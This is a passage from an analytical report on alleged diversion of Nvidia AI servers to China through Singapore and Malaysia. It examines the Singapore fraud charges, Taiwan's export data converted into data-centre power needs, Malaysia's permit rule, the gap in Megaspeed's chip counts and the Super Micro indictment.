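The Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026) alleges that Wei, Woon and Aperia International's chief financial officer, Jenny Lim, conspired to deceive Dell, Super Micro and Asus between November 2023 and February 2025. They allegedly told these suppliers that a company in the Aperia group would be the end user of the servers. Li, who controlled a separate company called Luxuriate Your Life, allegedly told Super Micro twice in November 2023 that he was an employee of that company and that it would keep the servers and lease them to others.

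Prosecutors can prove this kind of fraud without proving that any chip reached China. This matters because Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, as the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) explains. It does prosecute companies that lie to their suppliers. An end-user statement of the kind BIS recommends can therefore be useful even when the seller cannot check it, because a false one may be a crime in the buyer's own country. In Singapore the maximum sentence is 20 years in prison for each charge.

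The investigators have had more trouble tracing the servers. According to the ministry, companies under investigation bought servers and exported them through Singapore to Malaysia, and the servers never entered the Singapore market. The police needed records from other countries and from Super Micro to learn whether the servers then left Malaysia. The ministry says Super Micro cooperated only to a limited extent, and that American authorities have provided limited information despite repeated requests since July 2025. Some press reports go further than the charges. *Exec pleads no guilty in Singapore over alleged smuggling of Nvidia chips* (Hess, 2026) describes an alleged scheme to reroute the servers to China, but the police statement names no final destination.

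The police had looked into 22 individuals and companies by April 2026, when prosecutors charged Lim, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Fourth Individual Charged In Relation To The Case Involving Fraud* (2026). In July prosecutors added fraud and money-laundering charges and charged companies for the first time: Luxuriate Your Life and three in the Aperia group. Wei faces 11 charges. Prosecutors accuse him of spending S$38 million of criminal proceeds on a house worth about S$55 million, which the police have barred him from selling. Alkhatib (2026) reports in *Nvidia chips case* that Wei and the three Aperia companies are contesting every charge, and that their lawyers want the court to consider how much the rules were changing at the time.

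On 13 November 2026, prosecutors brought 41 charges against a fifth person, Shi Bingzhe, raising the total to five people and six companies. Shi was an officer of two firms, Superphi and NJ Global Financial, that allegedly acquired 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions. AsiaOne describes the charges both as money laundering and as consenting to fraud. It reports a maximum sentence of ten years per charge, which matches the laundering offence in the police's earlier list. No verdict has been reached on any of the allegations.

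If the 917 servers held eight H100s each, they would have drawn about 9.4 MW before cooling. A company that meant to operate them would have needed a substantial data centre, and a supplier could have asked where it was. But Aperia allegedly bought from three suppliers, so each may have seen only part of the total. The later transfers averaged 22 servers, worth about $6 million at the Shreya price. An order of that size would be unremarkable for a small cloud company in Singapore.

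### Taiwan's exports to Malaysia

Customs statistics record where goods go, so central invoicing does not distort them in the same way. Taiwan's are especially useful because much of the world's AI hardware ships from there. In March 2025, Taiwan exported $1.87 billion of computer systems to Malaysia, 366% more than a year earlier, which implies an increase of nearly $1.5 billion from about $400 million.

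The trade category covers computer systems in general, though some accounts described all of this trade as GPUs, the graphics processing units that Nvidia sells as AI chips. The category includes ordinary servers with no AI chips, such as those that run a bank's accounts, while loose chips and circuit boards may be counted separately as parts. A rise this steep in early 2025 very probably consisted largely of AI servers, but the category alone doesn't show their share.

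Part of this growth was worldwide. Nvidia's revenue in the quarter from late January to 27 April 2025 was $44.1 billion, 69% more than the $26.0 billion of a year earlier. If Taiwan's computer exports to Malaysia had grown at the same rate, they would have reached about $680 million in March. The other $1.19 billion is growth specific to Malaysia. Economists used the same method for Russia's neighbours, but it is cruder here because Nvidia's worldwide revenue is only a rough stand-in for the demand Malaysia would normally have had. It also cannot separate diversion from an unusually fast expansion of Malaysian data centres.

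### From dollars to megawatts

Electricity is a better test, because servers that stay in Malaysia eventually need power there. Converting import values into power demand requires a price per server, and two shipments give a range. The Shreya servers averaged $270,000 each. In October 2026, Malaysian customs seized 30 AI servers worth $12.2 million, or about $407,000 each, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026).

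The table assumes that the entire $1.87 billion was spent on AI servers with eight chips each. It uses the maximum power draw of Nvidia's H100 machine (10.2 kW) for the cheaper server and that of the newer B200 machine (14.3 kW) for the more expensive one. The last row adds 25% for cooling and other overhead, as in the first section.

| | Cheaper server | Dearer server |
|---|---|---|
| Price per server | $270,000 | $407,000 |
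| Number of servers | 6,900 | 4,600 |
| AI chips | 55,400 | 36,800 |
| Power for the servers | 71 MW | 66 MW |
| Power with overhead | 88 MW | 82 MW |

The number of chips differs by half between the two columns, but the power needed is nearly the same because the more expensive machines also draw more. As a rule of thumb, each $1 billion of AI servers needs 40 to 50 MW of data-centre power.

The higher result, 88 MW, is an upper bound. If ordinary servers made up half of the exports by value, the AI servers would need only 44 MW. The bound holds only if customs declarations are honest. The 30 servers that Malaysia seized had been shipped as "electric components", and goods misdescribed in this way would not appear in the computer category.

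Industry estimates put Malaysia's data-centre capacity at 1.4 GW in November 2026 (Teoh, 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling*). The March 2025 exports would fill at most 6% of that. Capacity was smaller in March 2025, and if it was a third of the later figure, or about 470 MW, they would have needed up to 19% of it. That would be a lot for a single month, since customers were already using much of the space, but a country opening large new data centres could have managed it.

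A long run of months with imports at March 2025's level, made up mostly of AI servers, would have left a growing number of machines with nowhere to run, though one or two such months would not. Even if Malaysia had had no data centres in March 2025 and had built its full 1.4 GW over the next 20 months, it would have added an average of 70 MW a month, less than the 88 MW that a month of imports like March's could require. The capacity it actually added for AI was smaller, because it already had a good deal of capacity in March and some of what it added was for other uses.

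### Diversion, building and early buying

The building boom is the best-documented of the competing explanations. Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Teoh reports that data centres made up 0.4% of the investment Malaysia approved in 2021 and 43.9% in the first half of 2026, when they accounted for RM95.8 billion, or about $23 billion. Some of the approved projects will never be built. But the 1.4 GW of capacity exists, and its operators had to equip it. Malaysia makes few AI servers, so imports would jump even if no chips were being diverted.

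Buyers also had a reason to hurry in March 2025. The AI Diffusion Rule would have limited how many advanced chips countries such as Malaysia could import. Companies were due to start complying on 15 May, and until 13 May they had to assume BIS would enforce it. A data-centre company that expected to need servers in the autumn would sensibly have ordered them for spring delivery. Diverters would have had the same reason to hurry, so the timing is weak evidence of who was buying.

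The March total alone is not enough to choose among these explanations, but they lead to different expectations about what happens next. If companies were buying early, imports should fall once the deadline has passed, and the servers should sit in warehouses until their buildings are ready. If they were filling new data centres, imports of transformers and cooling equipment should rise too, and electricity use should rise within months. Under large-scale diversion, imports could stay high without a matching rise in electricity use.

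Diversion could have contributed to the surge. The Singapore charges concern servers that went to Malaysia during the months before it. But if the US$390 million of servers had been shipped evenly over the 15 months the charges cover, they would have come to about $26 million a month, or 1.4% of the March total. Since they travelled through Singapore, Taiwan's statistics may not have counted them as exports to Malaysia. Even a much larger scheme would be hard to see in the national figure. If 5% of the March exports had gone on to China, that would have been a serious violation involving nearly 350 servers with some 2,800 chips.

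Another possibility is that the servers stay in Malaysia and Chinese companies use them over the internet. Teoh reports an industry estimate that about half of Malaysia's capacity serves the Chinese market. American rules largely allowed such remote use until November 2026. Nvidia itself required its cloud partners to limit Chinese business to 49% of their services and to supply some information about their customers. Malaysian law does not require data centres to reveal their end users. Chinese demand can therefore cause a surge in imports even if every chip stays where the seller sent it.

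Data-centre construction and early buying before the deadline probably account for most of the March figure. Both the boom and the deadline are well documented, and the country's data centres could have held that quantity. As in the first section's example of a country in a data-centre boom, a customer's location in Malaysia in 2025 was therefore weak evidence for or against diversion. A seller would have learned far more by asking which building the servers were for, a question that later became important at the Malaysian sites of the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed.

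### Malaysia's permit rule

The American government asked Malaysia for help at about the time of the surge. In March 2025 Zafrul Aziz, then trade minister, said that Washington wanted Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips into the country and make sure that the servers reached their intended data centres. This was difficult because Malaysia did not require a licence to import AI chips, and a customs form that describes a machine only as a "computer" does not show whether it contains H100s.

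In July 2025 Malaysia began requiring a permit to send high-performance American AI chips out of the country. The rule covers exports as well as transit and transshipment, in which goods pass through Malaysia on their way elsewhere. If it covered only exports, a diverter could route chips through a Malaysian airport without importing them. Malaysia still requires no licence to bring the chips in.

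Customs officers can now stop a shipment because it lacks a permit, without having to prove that it is going to China. In October 2026 they did so with the 30 falsely declared servers, found in the free trade zone of the country's main airport while in transit between two other Asian countries. Officials linked them to a syndicate behind five smuggling attempts, including a shipment of 72 servers seized in June. The two seizures total 102 servers, about 1.5% of the number that could have been bought for the value of the March 2025 exports. Nobody knows how many others got through. An analyst looking for unusual computer imports would probably have missed the October shipment, because it was only passing through and was falsely described.

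The permit rule for AI servers leaving the country is weak because the country does not keep good track of how many it imports. Suppose a company imports 1,000 AI servers and a year later has 700. If the authorities had a record of the 1,000, they could ask where the other 300 went and whether the company had permits for them. Without that record, they depend on finding the servers at the border.

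Malaysia faced this problem in November 2026, when American suspicions about Megaspeed became a public scandal. Teoh reports that the trade ministry said it was checking with customs whether anyone had re-exported chips from Malaysia and, if so, whether they had done so lawfully. This was some 20 months after the American request. *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (Malaysiakini, 2026) adds that the government planned to notify all 117 approved data-centre projects of the new American requirements once Washington had officially communicated them.

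On 1 December the current trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament that Malaysia had asked the United States for the names of the companies importing Nvidia's chips. He asked how Washington expected Malaysia to enforce the controls "if we don't even know who are importing these chips", according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). With the names, officials could follow shipments in a public registry and check that the chips had not been sent elsewhere. Malaysia has a strong reason to cooperate, since its semiconductor trade with the United States is worth RM233 billion, or about $57 billion. But Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said the same day that his government would not accept conditions that kept Chinese companies from investing in the country.

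The US government may not have a complete list of buyers to share. American export filings cover goods that leave the United States, but many AI servers go to Malaysia by air from Taiwan, and most of those shipments needed no American licence before November 2026. Nvidia and the server builders each know only some of the buyers.

The American licence requirement of November 2026 should gradually fill this gap, because BIS will learn who is buying from licence applications and reports on exempt sales. Morrison Foerster notes that the requirement also applies to transfers within the five countries, so a Malaysian company that resells its servers to a neighbour may need a licence too. BIS will not learn from the requirement who owns the servers that arrived during the boom.

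The new rule will also make the import figures harder to interpret. Even before BIS published it, bankers told Teoh that about half of the financing deals for planned Malaysian data centres had stalled and that delays of up to six months were likely. Imports of AI servers may well fall in 2027, but a fall would not prove that the earlier shipments were going to China, because honest companies waiting for licences and loans would also buy less.

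## Megaspeed: more chips bought than were counted in its data centres

Megaspeed International, a Singaporean company that rents out AI computing power, became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia less than three years after its founding in 2023. Most of its operations are in Malaysia, where the data-centre boom made large imports look ordinary. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) quotes Bloomberg figures showing that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but that Nvidia had catalogued equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at its sites. American investigators have been examining whether Megaspeed sent chips to China. The company denies breaking any law, and no court has found that it did.

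### From a gaming company to a billion-dollar buyer

Megaspeed began as the overseas arm of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud-computing company whose owners include China's central government and several local governments. 7Road split it off in 2023, and it took the name Megaspeed, according to a New York Times investigation reproduced in ABS News Service's *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (2025).

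7Road sold the new company, Megaspeed, to a British Virgin Islands company controlled by Huang Le, also known as Alice Huang. Thairath Online's *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025) describes her as Megaspeed's founder. Her company soon resold Megaspeed, in November 2023, to a Singaporean shell company belonging to Tan Yong Pong, who later became Megaspeed's chief executive. Four days after the sale, Megaspeed became an official Nvidia Cloud Partner, a status for companies that rent out Nvidia's chips.

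The ownership matters because of the licence requirement for companies with a Chinese headquarters or parent, which took effect that same month. Nvidia's compliance team concluded that Megaspeed's owner was based outside China and had no Chinese shareholders. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that works from public records, found a network of ultimate owners who may have ties to China. If Megaspeed's real headquarters was in China, its suppliers would have needed licences even for chips that never left Malaysia.

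Large shipments began in mid-2024 and went to Speedmatrix, a subsidiary Megaspeed had set up in Malaysia. According to the Times, Megaspeed bought $1 billion of Nvidia technology in three months and roughly another $1 billion over the next nine. Most of it came from Aivres, the California subsidiary of the Chinese server builder Inspur. The United States put Inspur on its Entity List in 2023 for supporting the Chinese military, but legal experts told the Times that Aivres can buy Nvidia's chips freely because it is an American company.

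Bloomberg later used Malaysian and Indonesian customs records to calculate a much higher total of at least $4.6 billion by November 2025. In a letter of 11 November 2026, the Senate Banking Committee (2026) put the purchases since June 2024 at more than $4.8 billion. Bloomberg also found Megaspeed made most of its purchases in the six weeks before 15 May 2025, the compliance date of the AI Diffusion Rule, according to Cryptopolitan's *Megaspeed’s Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns* (2025).

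If "most" refers to value, Megaspeed bought more than $2.3 billion of hardware in those six weeks, which exceeds the value of all the computers Taiwan exported to Malaysia in March 2025. That is hard to reconcile with the Times's figure of about $1 billion over nine months. The Times used a different trade database and traced shipments to a single subsidiary, so it probably missed some of Megaspeed's purchases.

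### Warning signs at the time of sale

Nvidia officials told the Times that Megaspeed had not raised any red flags, but Aaron Bartnick, who worked on technology security in the Biden administration, thought it had raised many. The table matches the main red flags to the tests that BIS sets for sellers.

| What a seller could have found | Test it met | How much it showed |
|---|---|---|
| A company founded in 2023 that went from no purchases to $1 billion in three months | Purchase history | Little by itself, since most new cloud companies would meet this test |
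| $5.7 million in cash at the end of 2023 and no known source for the billions it spent | Who owns the customer | A reason to ask for the names of lenders and investors |
| A Chinese parent until 2023, then two changes of owner | Location of the headquarters and ultimate parent | A strong reason to investigate ownership, but no evidence of where the chips would go |
| A near-empty office in Singapore and a run-down storefront outside Kuala Lumpur | Address and public presence | Not much, since a cloud company needs few office staff |
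| Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, as a major customer | Cloud users | Chinese use of the chips, which was largely legal if they stayed abroad |
| A computing cluster whose location a company presentation gave only as "a specific area" | Installation address | A strong reason to ask for the address |
| Orders that would eventually need about 220 MW | Power, cooling and space at the site | A great deal, if the seller compared it with what the sites could supply |

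Reporters described the offices in 2025, so a seller would have had to visit earlier to learn the same thing. The presentation was in Mandarin and dates from 2024, and its vague wording might have been ordinary discretion about a customer's site. But investigators also identified a Chinese company that used the same branding, claimed to have staff in Southeast Asia, and advertised for people to work on restricted Nvidia chips near a Shanghai site.

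Several of these signs overlap, because a new company typically has no purchase history, little cash and a small office. The spending was about 800 times the cash on hand, but new cloud companies commonly build with borrowed money or customers' advance payments. The unnamed site and the history with 7Road are more informative, because the company's newness does not explain them.

Malaysia's building boom made Megaspeed's location a poor guide to whether its chips were being diverted. The suspicious facts were about the customer, and Nvidia was in a good position to see them. Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling* describes Nvidia's sales through intermediaries. Such sales can hide the buyer, but Nvidia had made Megaspeed an official partner before the large shipments began.

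BIS published its red flags for AI chips two days before Megaspeed's buying rush ended, so Nvidia and Aivres did not have them when Megaspeed placed most of its orders. But the older, more general red flags already required them to ask questions about a buyer that had recently belonged to a Chinese company.

### What Nvidia found at the sites

Nvidia visited Megaspeed's facilities several times. After a visit in October 2025, Nvidia spokesman John Rizzo said that employees had found no evidence of diversion and that Megaspeed was running "a small commercial cloud, like many other companies throughout the world". "Small" is an odd description, because Megaspeed was Nvidia's largest customer in the region and the 86,000 chips catalogued at its sites would need nearly 140 MW if they were all H100s.

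In mid-November Nvidia said it had confirmed through visits that the chips "are where they are supposed to be". By mid-December it was saying it had identified "substantially" all of the products and would visit again. Cryptopolitan reports that an Nvidia official said the company had also inspected separate warehouses and confirmed that the hardware there had not gone to China. But the official declined to say whether the number in storage matched the number missing from the data centres.

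The most important figure is the difference between the number of chips shipped to Megaspeed and the number in its data centres. Inspectors can count only the chips on site, so they can detect diversion only by comparing that count with shipments. Nvidia has publicly stated the conclusion of this comparison, but not the numbers behind it.

Megaspeed imported many Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, but Nvidia's teams saw only a few thousand of them in the data centres. According to summaries of Bloomberg's report, Blackwells made up more than half of the imports. If that means half of the 136,000 chips, more than 60,000 Blackwells were absent, which is more than the 50,000 chips missing in total. The share may therefore refer to value, or Nvidia may have counted the Blackwells on a different date from the 86,000. In either case, most of the missing chips were probably Blackwells,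 and Epoch AI assumes that 80% were.

### What could explain the missing 50,000

The capacity gap is 37% of Megaspeed's imports. Several explanations are possible, and more than one could be true.

The chips could have been in storage. If they came in servers of eight, 50,000 chips would fill 6,250 servers, which would cover roughly the area of a football pitch at one server to a pallet with no stacking. A company that rushed to buy before a deadline could easily have received servers before its buildings were ready. But leaving them idle would be expensive. Epoch AI values the missing hardware at about $1.7 billion. Spread evenly over a useful life of five years, that is a loss of about $170 million every six months, and most of the Blackwells had arrived more than six months before Bloomberg's report. Counting serial numbers in the warehouses would settle whether the chips were there.

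Some servers may have arrived after Nvidia's count or still been in transit. Another batch of Blackwells came in November 2025, and Bloomberg's import total runs to the end of that period. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bloomberg later found Megaspeed had imported $787 million of Nvidia hardware after Nvidia cut it off in 2025. At the server prices used in the previous section, that would be about 15,000 to 23,000 chips. Even if all of them arrived after the count, more than half of the gap would remain.

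A third possibility is that the chips are running in a data centre that Nvidia did not visit. Including cooling, 50,000 chips would draw about 80 MW if they were all H100s and 110 MW if they were all Blackwells. A site of that size would have a large electricity contract, and the utility's records would show when it started drawing power. Megaspeed could end much of the speculation by naming such a site and showing its electricity bills.

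The import figures could also be wrong. Bloomberg's total combines the customs records of two countries, so a server that entered Malaysia and later moved to Indonesia might be counted twice. Analysts also have to convert servers and racks into chips, and a wrong assumption about one product could miscount thousands of them. As a rough check, $4.6 billion divided by 136,000 chips is about $34,000 per chip, almost exactly the per-chip price of the Dell servers sent to Russia, so the conversion is not wildly wrong. But this check would miss double counting, which inflates the value and the number of chips equally.

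Counting errors do not easily explain why so few Blackwells were found in Megaspeed's data centres, because most such errors would affect older chips too. Storage would explain it, since the Blackwells arrived last, and diversion would too, since they were worth the most to buyers in China. Megaspeed may also have lawfully resold some servers to companies in other countries, in which case it should have invoices and shipping documents.

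If Megaspeed diverted the chips, some of their serial numbers should turn up in China, and its accounts should contain payments that its rental business does not explain. Public shipping records are unlikely to show much, because a large operation could use false paperwork to go unnoticed. C4ADS searched these records and found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million in total, less than 1% of the value of Megaspeed's missing hardware.

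Because of this uncertainty, Epoch AI assumes that Megaspeed diverted anywhere from none of the 50,000 chips to all of them. It converts the missing chips into about 111,000 H100-equivalents, a unit that measures computing power by the number of Nvidia H100s needed to match it. That is about 40% of all the diverted or missing computing power in the cases it lists from 2024 and 2025. An estimate of smuggling to China therefore depends quite heavily on whether Nvidia's warehouse visits accounted for these chips.

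### The Commerce Department's inquiry

The Commerce Department started investigating Megaspeed in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity while monitoring for diverted chips, according to its *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026). Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, told lawmakers that late that year the authorities had asked for records relating to Megaspeed, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Counsel Details 2024 U.S. Records Request on Megaspeed* (2026). In May 2025 BIS requested a broader set of sales records from Nvidia. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents and Singaporean officers inspected the company and interviewed Alice Huang.

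For the rest of 2025, Nvidia publicly defended Megaspeed, although it had already stopped selling to the company. A seller may drop a customer under investigation without concluding that it is guilty, but readers of Nvidia's statements would not have guessed that sales had stopped. The listing did not stop the supply, as the later $787 million of imports shows. Most of Megaspeed's chips had come from a server builder, so a ban on sales by Nvidia could work only if its partners also enforced it.

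In November 2026 the Times and Bloomberg reported that officials had restricted the investigation. In August 2025 Teter told the agents on the case by email that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, had given Nvidia permission to contact them. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the agents declined a meeting and forwarded the emails to Kessler, who told them to keep following procedure strictly. Some officials thought the contact had broken procedure and could taint the case.

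Agents were also told to clear all contact with Nvidia through Kessler and, separately, not to name Megaspeed in outside communications. YAC News' *U.S. officials restricted Nvidia chip-smuggling inquiry after lawyer's call* (2026), which summarises the two newspapers' reporting, notes that Teter had telephoned Kessler some weeks before the instruction about Nvidia. The Commerce Department has not identified who gave that instruction. The timing does not prove that the call led to the instruction, or that the instruction changed any decision in the case.

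The accounts also differ on why the case left Commerce. According to the joint statement, the Justice Department took the lead in the criminal investigation after the June inspection, which sounds like a routine handover. The Times described an abrupt halt late in 2025. Slashdot's *Commerce Dept. Chip Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention* (2026) quotes an extract from the Times report in which people familiar with the case say that officials transferred it quickly to protect it from any suggestion of improper influence. If they are right, Nvidia's contact with Kessler may have prompted the transfer, and the transfer may still have helped the investigation.

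CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (2026) cites sources who accuse Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and his deputies of obstructing chip-smuggling cases. One source said that cases "died inside Commerce", and investigators reportedly turned to the FBI instead. Nobody has yet tested these claims under oath. The Senate Banking Committee has authorised a subpoena for Lutnick if he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

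The officials and companies involved reject the accusations. A BIS spokesman said the agency conducts all enforcement "strictly by the book" and that enforcement was at an all-time high. Nvidia said Teter had contacted the department to provide information, understand the rules and help stop illegal shipments. Megaspeed says it complies with all applicable laws, including American export controls.

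In their letter, the senators asked the administration to preserve its records on the case, including those on the transfer. They complained that officials had known about concerns over Megaspeed but had not stopped it from getting more chips. BIS could have added the company to the Entity List but had not by 10 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Has Not Added Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist* (2026).

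### How Nvidia's position changed

In May 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang (no relation to Alice Huang), said there was no evidence of any AI chip diversion. BIS asked Nvidia for its records on Megaspeed that same month, several months after the earlier request that Teter described. It is not clear how much Jensen Huang knew about either request when he spoke.

Huang gave a different answer when he testified before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he said (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He said the smuggling happens after Nvidia has sold its chips to computer makers, and that it was hard to know end users because "they're not my customers". This explanation holds for many buyers but fits Megaspeed less well, because Nvidia had made it a partner and inspected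 its sites.

In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang said, "I did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips to China". He acknowledged that recent reports had raised further questions and promised that Nvidia would keep investigating. He also told the senators that Nvidia was looking into companies linked to Megaspeed, some of which it had learned about only from the press. If any of them bought chips, Nvidia's earlier reviews may have covered only part of the group's purchases.

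He also wrote that he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer that it "believed was diverting or would divert chips to China". This is narrower than the May 2025 claim because it covers only what Nvidia believed, not where the chips went. It is also narrower than the EAR's standard of knowledge, which includes awareness of a high probability of diversion. The legal question is therefore what Nvidia saw in 2024 and 2025 and how it followed up.

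Two days before the Senate hearing, House lawmakers had questioned Jensen Huang in private for more than 11 hours. CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips* (2026) reports that he mostly answered that he did not know or did not recall, though he had said for years that he was certain nobody was diverting Nvidia's chips to China. Senators also raised a possible conflict of interest, because he had acknowledged a close personal relationship with Alice Huang. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) shows that Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused him of repeatedly lying to justify his chip sales to China. Nvidia said the testimony had made its compliance with export laws clear, and Jensen Huang pointed to new compliance posts and software for locating chips. A Justice Department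 official told Newsweek on the day of the hearing that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by him or Nvidia.

### The charges of December 2026

Five days later, on 8 December, the Justice Department made its most specific public allegation about Megaspeed. A newly unsealed superseding indictment, which replaces an earlier one, accuses Shuwei "Sam" Shao of conspiring with Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang and others to divert servers containing Nvidia chips to China, according to Chastain's *DOJ Targets Alleged NVIDIA Chip Pipeline to China Involving Megaspeed* (2026). Scripps News' *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026) describes Shao as a Chinese electronics executive who allegedly acted on Megaspeed's behalf.

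The indictment charges the three men, not Megaspeed. Prosecutors still have to prove their case, but a grand jury has found enough evidence to charge people with diverting servers for the company. Reporters could not establish that much by comparing import records with site counts. The charges also weaken the claim that officials had buried the Megaspeed case, though they came about two years after Commerce began investigating. Singapore's police have also been investigating possible breaches of local law.

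The indictment may not explain the missing 50,000 chips. *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that it extends an existing case about servers made by Super Micro, but Malaysian records show that Megaspeed imported most of its chips from Aivres. In April 2026, Epoch AI thought that Megaspeed and the unnamed Southeast Asian buyer in the Super Micro case were different companies. If Super Micro's servers reached China through that other buyer, they may never have been among Megaspeed's imports, and investigators would still have to find the missing chips that Megaspeed did import.

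## Super Micro's Southeast Asian customer: orders beyond its capacity

Super Micro, a Californian company that builds AI servers, sold about $2.5 billion of them in 2024 and 2025 to a Southeast Asian customer that American prosecutors call Company-1. Prosecutors say the customer was a front for buyers in China. Super Micro's compliance staff noticed that Company-1's orders were growing, held up shipments and audited the customer, but the servers allegedly went to China anyway. Prosecutors blame two senior people at Super Micro who wanted the sales to go through.

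### The defendants and their pleas

A federal court in Manhattan unsealed the indictment on 19 March 2026. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* names three defendants. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, sat on its board and was its senior vice president for business development. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in its Taiwan office. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was a broker and contractor whom prosecutors call a "fixer". All three faced charges of conspiring to violate export controls, to smuggle goods out of the United States and to defraud the US government. The first charge carries up to 20 years in prison and the others up to five years each.

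Liaw pleaded not guilty on 1 April, according to Bloomberg Government's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026). AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reports that Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October to the three original charges and to conspiring to obstruct justice. He did so under a deal with prosecutors and will be sentenced in September 2027, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026). Chang has not appeared in court. Patel's *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (2026) reports that Liaw's trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027 because his lawyer disclosed that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena that might bear on his defence.

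The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) announced on 8 December the new version of the indictment, which added Shuwei Shao and the allegations about Megaspeed. Shao is a fugitive. The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reports that, according to prosecutors, he owns a company that develops parts for Chinese missile and radar systems, and some of the servers went to customers with ties to the Chinese military.

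Sun's plea means one participant has admitted in court that the scheme existed. It does not establish what Liaw or Chang did, and most of the details below are still allegations.

### Orders and checks in 2024 and 2025

Prosecutors say that Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China, then told executives at Company-1 what to order. Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the United States, sent them to its facilities in Taiwan, and then delivered them to Company-1 in Southeast Asia. Company-1 allegedly had a logistics firm repack them and ship them on to China. Under the red-flag rules, a seller should question a buyer's orders, but according to prosecutors, Super Micro's own executives had arranged these.

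Most of the dates in the following table come from the indictment, as reported in Gerut (2026), *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers*. The October 2024 entry comes from *Three Tied to Super Micro, OBON Indicted in Nvidia Chip Case* by Blockport, a less established source.

| Date | Company-1's orders | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| Year to June 2024 | $99.7 million, which made it Super Micro's 11th-largest customer | – |
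| October 2024 | Its imports of AI servers fall, then surge again later | A halt in shipments |
| Late 2024 | – | Super Micro's compliance team starts a first audit |
| January 2025 | Liaw presses for faster shipping | – |
| Late April to mid-May 2025 | At least $510 million of servers, all allegedly diverted to China | – |
| August 2025 | New orders within days of the audit | A second, stricter audit covers 2,107 units in three warehouses |
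| December 2025 | – | A BIS officer inspects a warehouse |

The $2.5 billion is what Company-1 bought over two years, while the $510 million is what prosecutors say went to China from a few weeks of shipments. Prosecutors allege that "massive quantities" went to China, but the announcement of the charges gives no total. Many news reports nonetheless treat the whole $2.5 billion as diverted.

Company-1's spending grew extremely fast, even for this market. If it spent $99.7 million in the year to June 2024, it must have spent at least $2.4 billion over the following 18 months, an average of at least $133 million a month and at least 16 times its earlier rate. In about three weeks in the spring of 2025, it bought five times as much as in the whole year to June 2024.

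Many honest customers were also buying far more, so a fairer test compares Company-1 with Super Micro's other customers. Company-1 accounted for 0.7% of Super Micro's revenue of about $15 billion in the year to June 2024. Its share was 5% over 2024 and 2025 together, according to The Wire China (2026). The general boom in AI servers cannot explain this roughly sevenfold increase in share. Super Micro was well placed to see the increase because it had all of these orders on its books.

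The timing of the spring surge was a weaker sign of diversion, because the AI Diffusion Rule's deadline in mid-May gave honest buyers a reason to hurry too. Liaw evidently had that deadline in mind in January 2025, when he texted an executive at Company-1, "We need to speed these up before May 13!"

### More servers than the customer could house

At the server prices used earlier for Malaysia, $2.5 billion would buy 6,100 to 9,300 servers holding 49,000 to 74,000 AI chips. The servers would need 100 to 125 MW of data-centre power, more than ten times the level at which BIS tells sellers to look more closely at a site. This assumes that Company-1 bought only eight-chip AI servers, but the result would still be about 50 MW if it had spent half the money on ordinary machines.

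The purchases in the year to June 2024 would have needed only 4 or 5 MW of power, which a customer could rent in an existing building. To run everything it bought afterwards, Company-1 would have needed more than 20 times as much power within 18 months. Few companies could get that much without a new grid connection and a large construction project, and a genuine customer would have had plenty of evidence of both.

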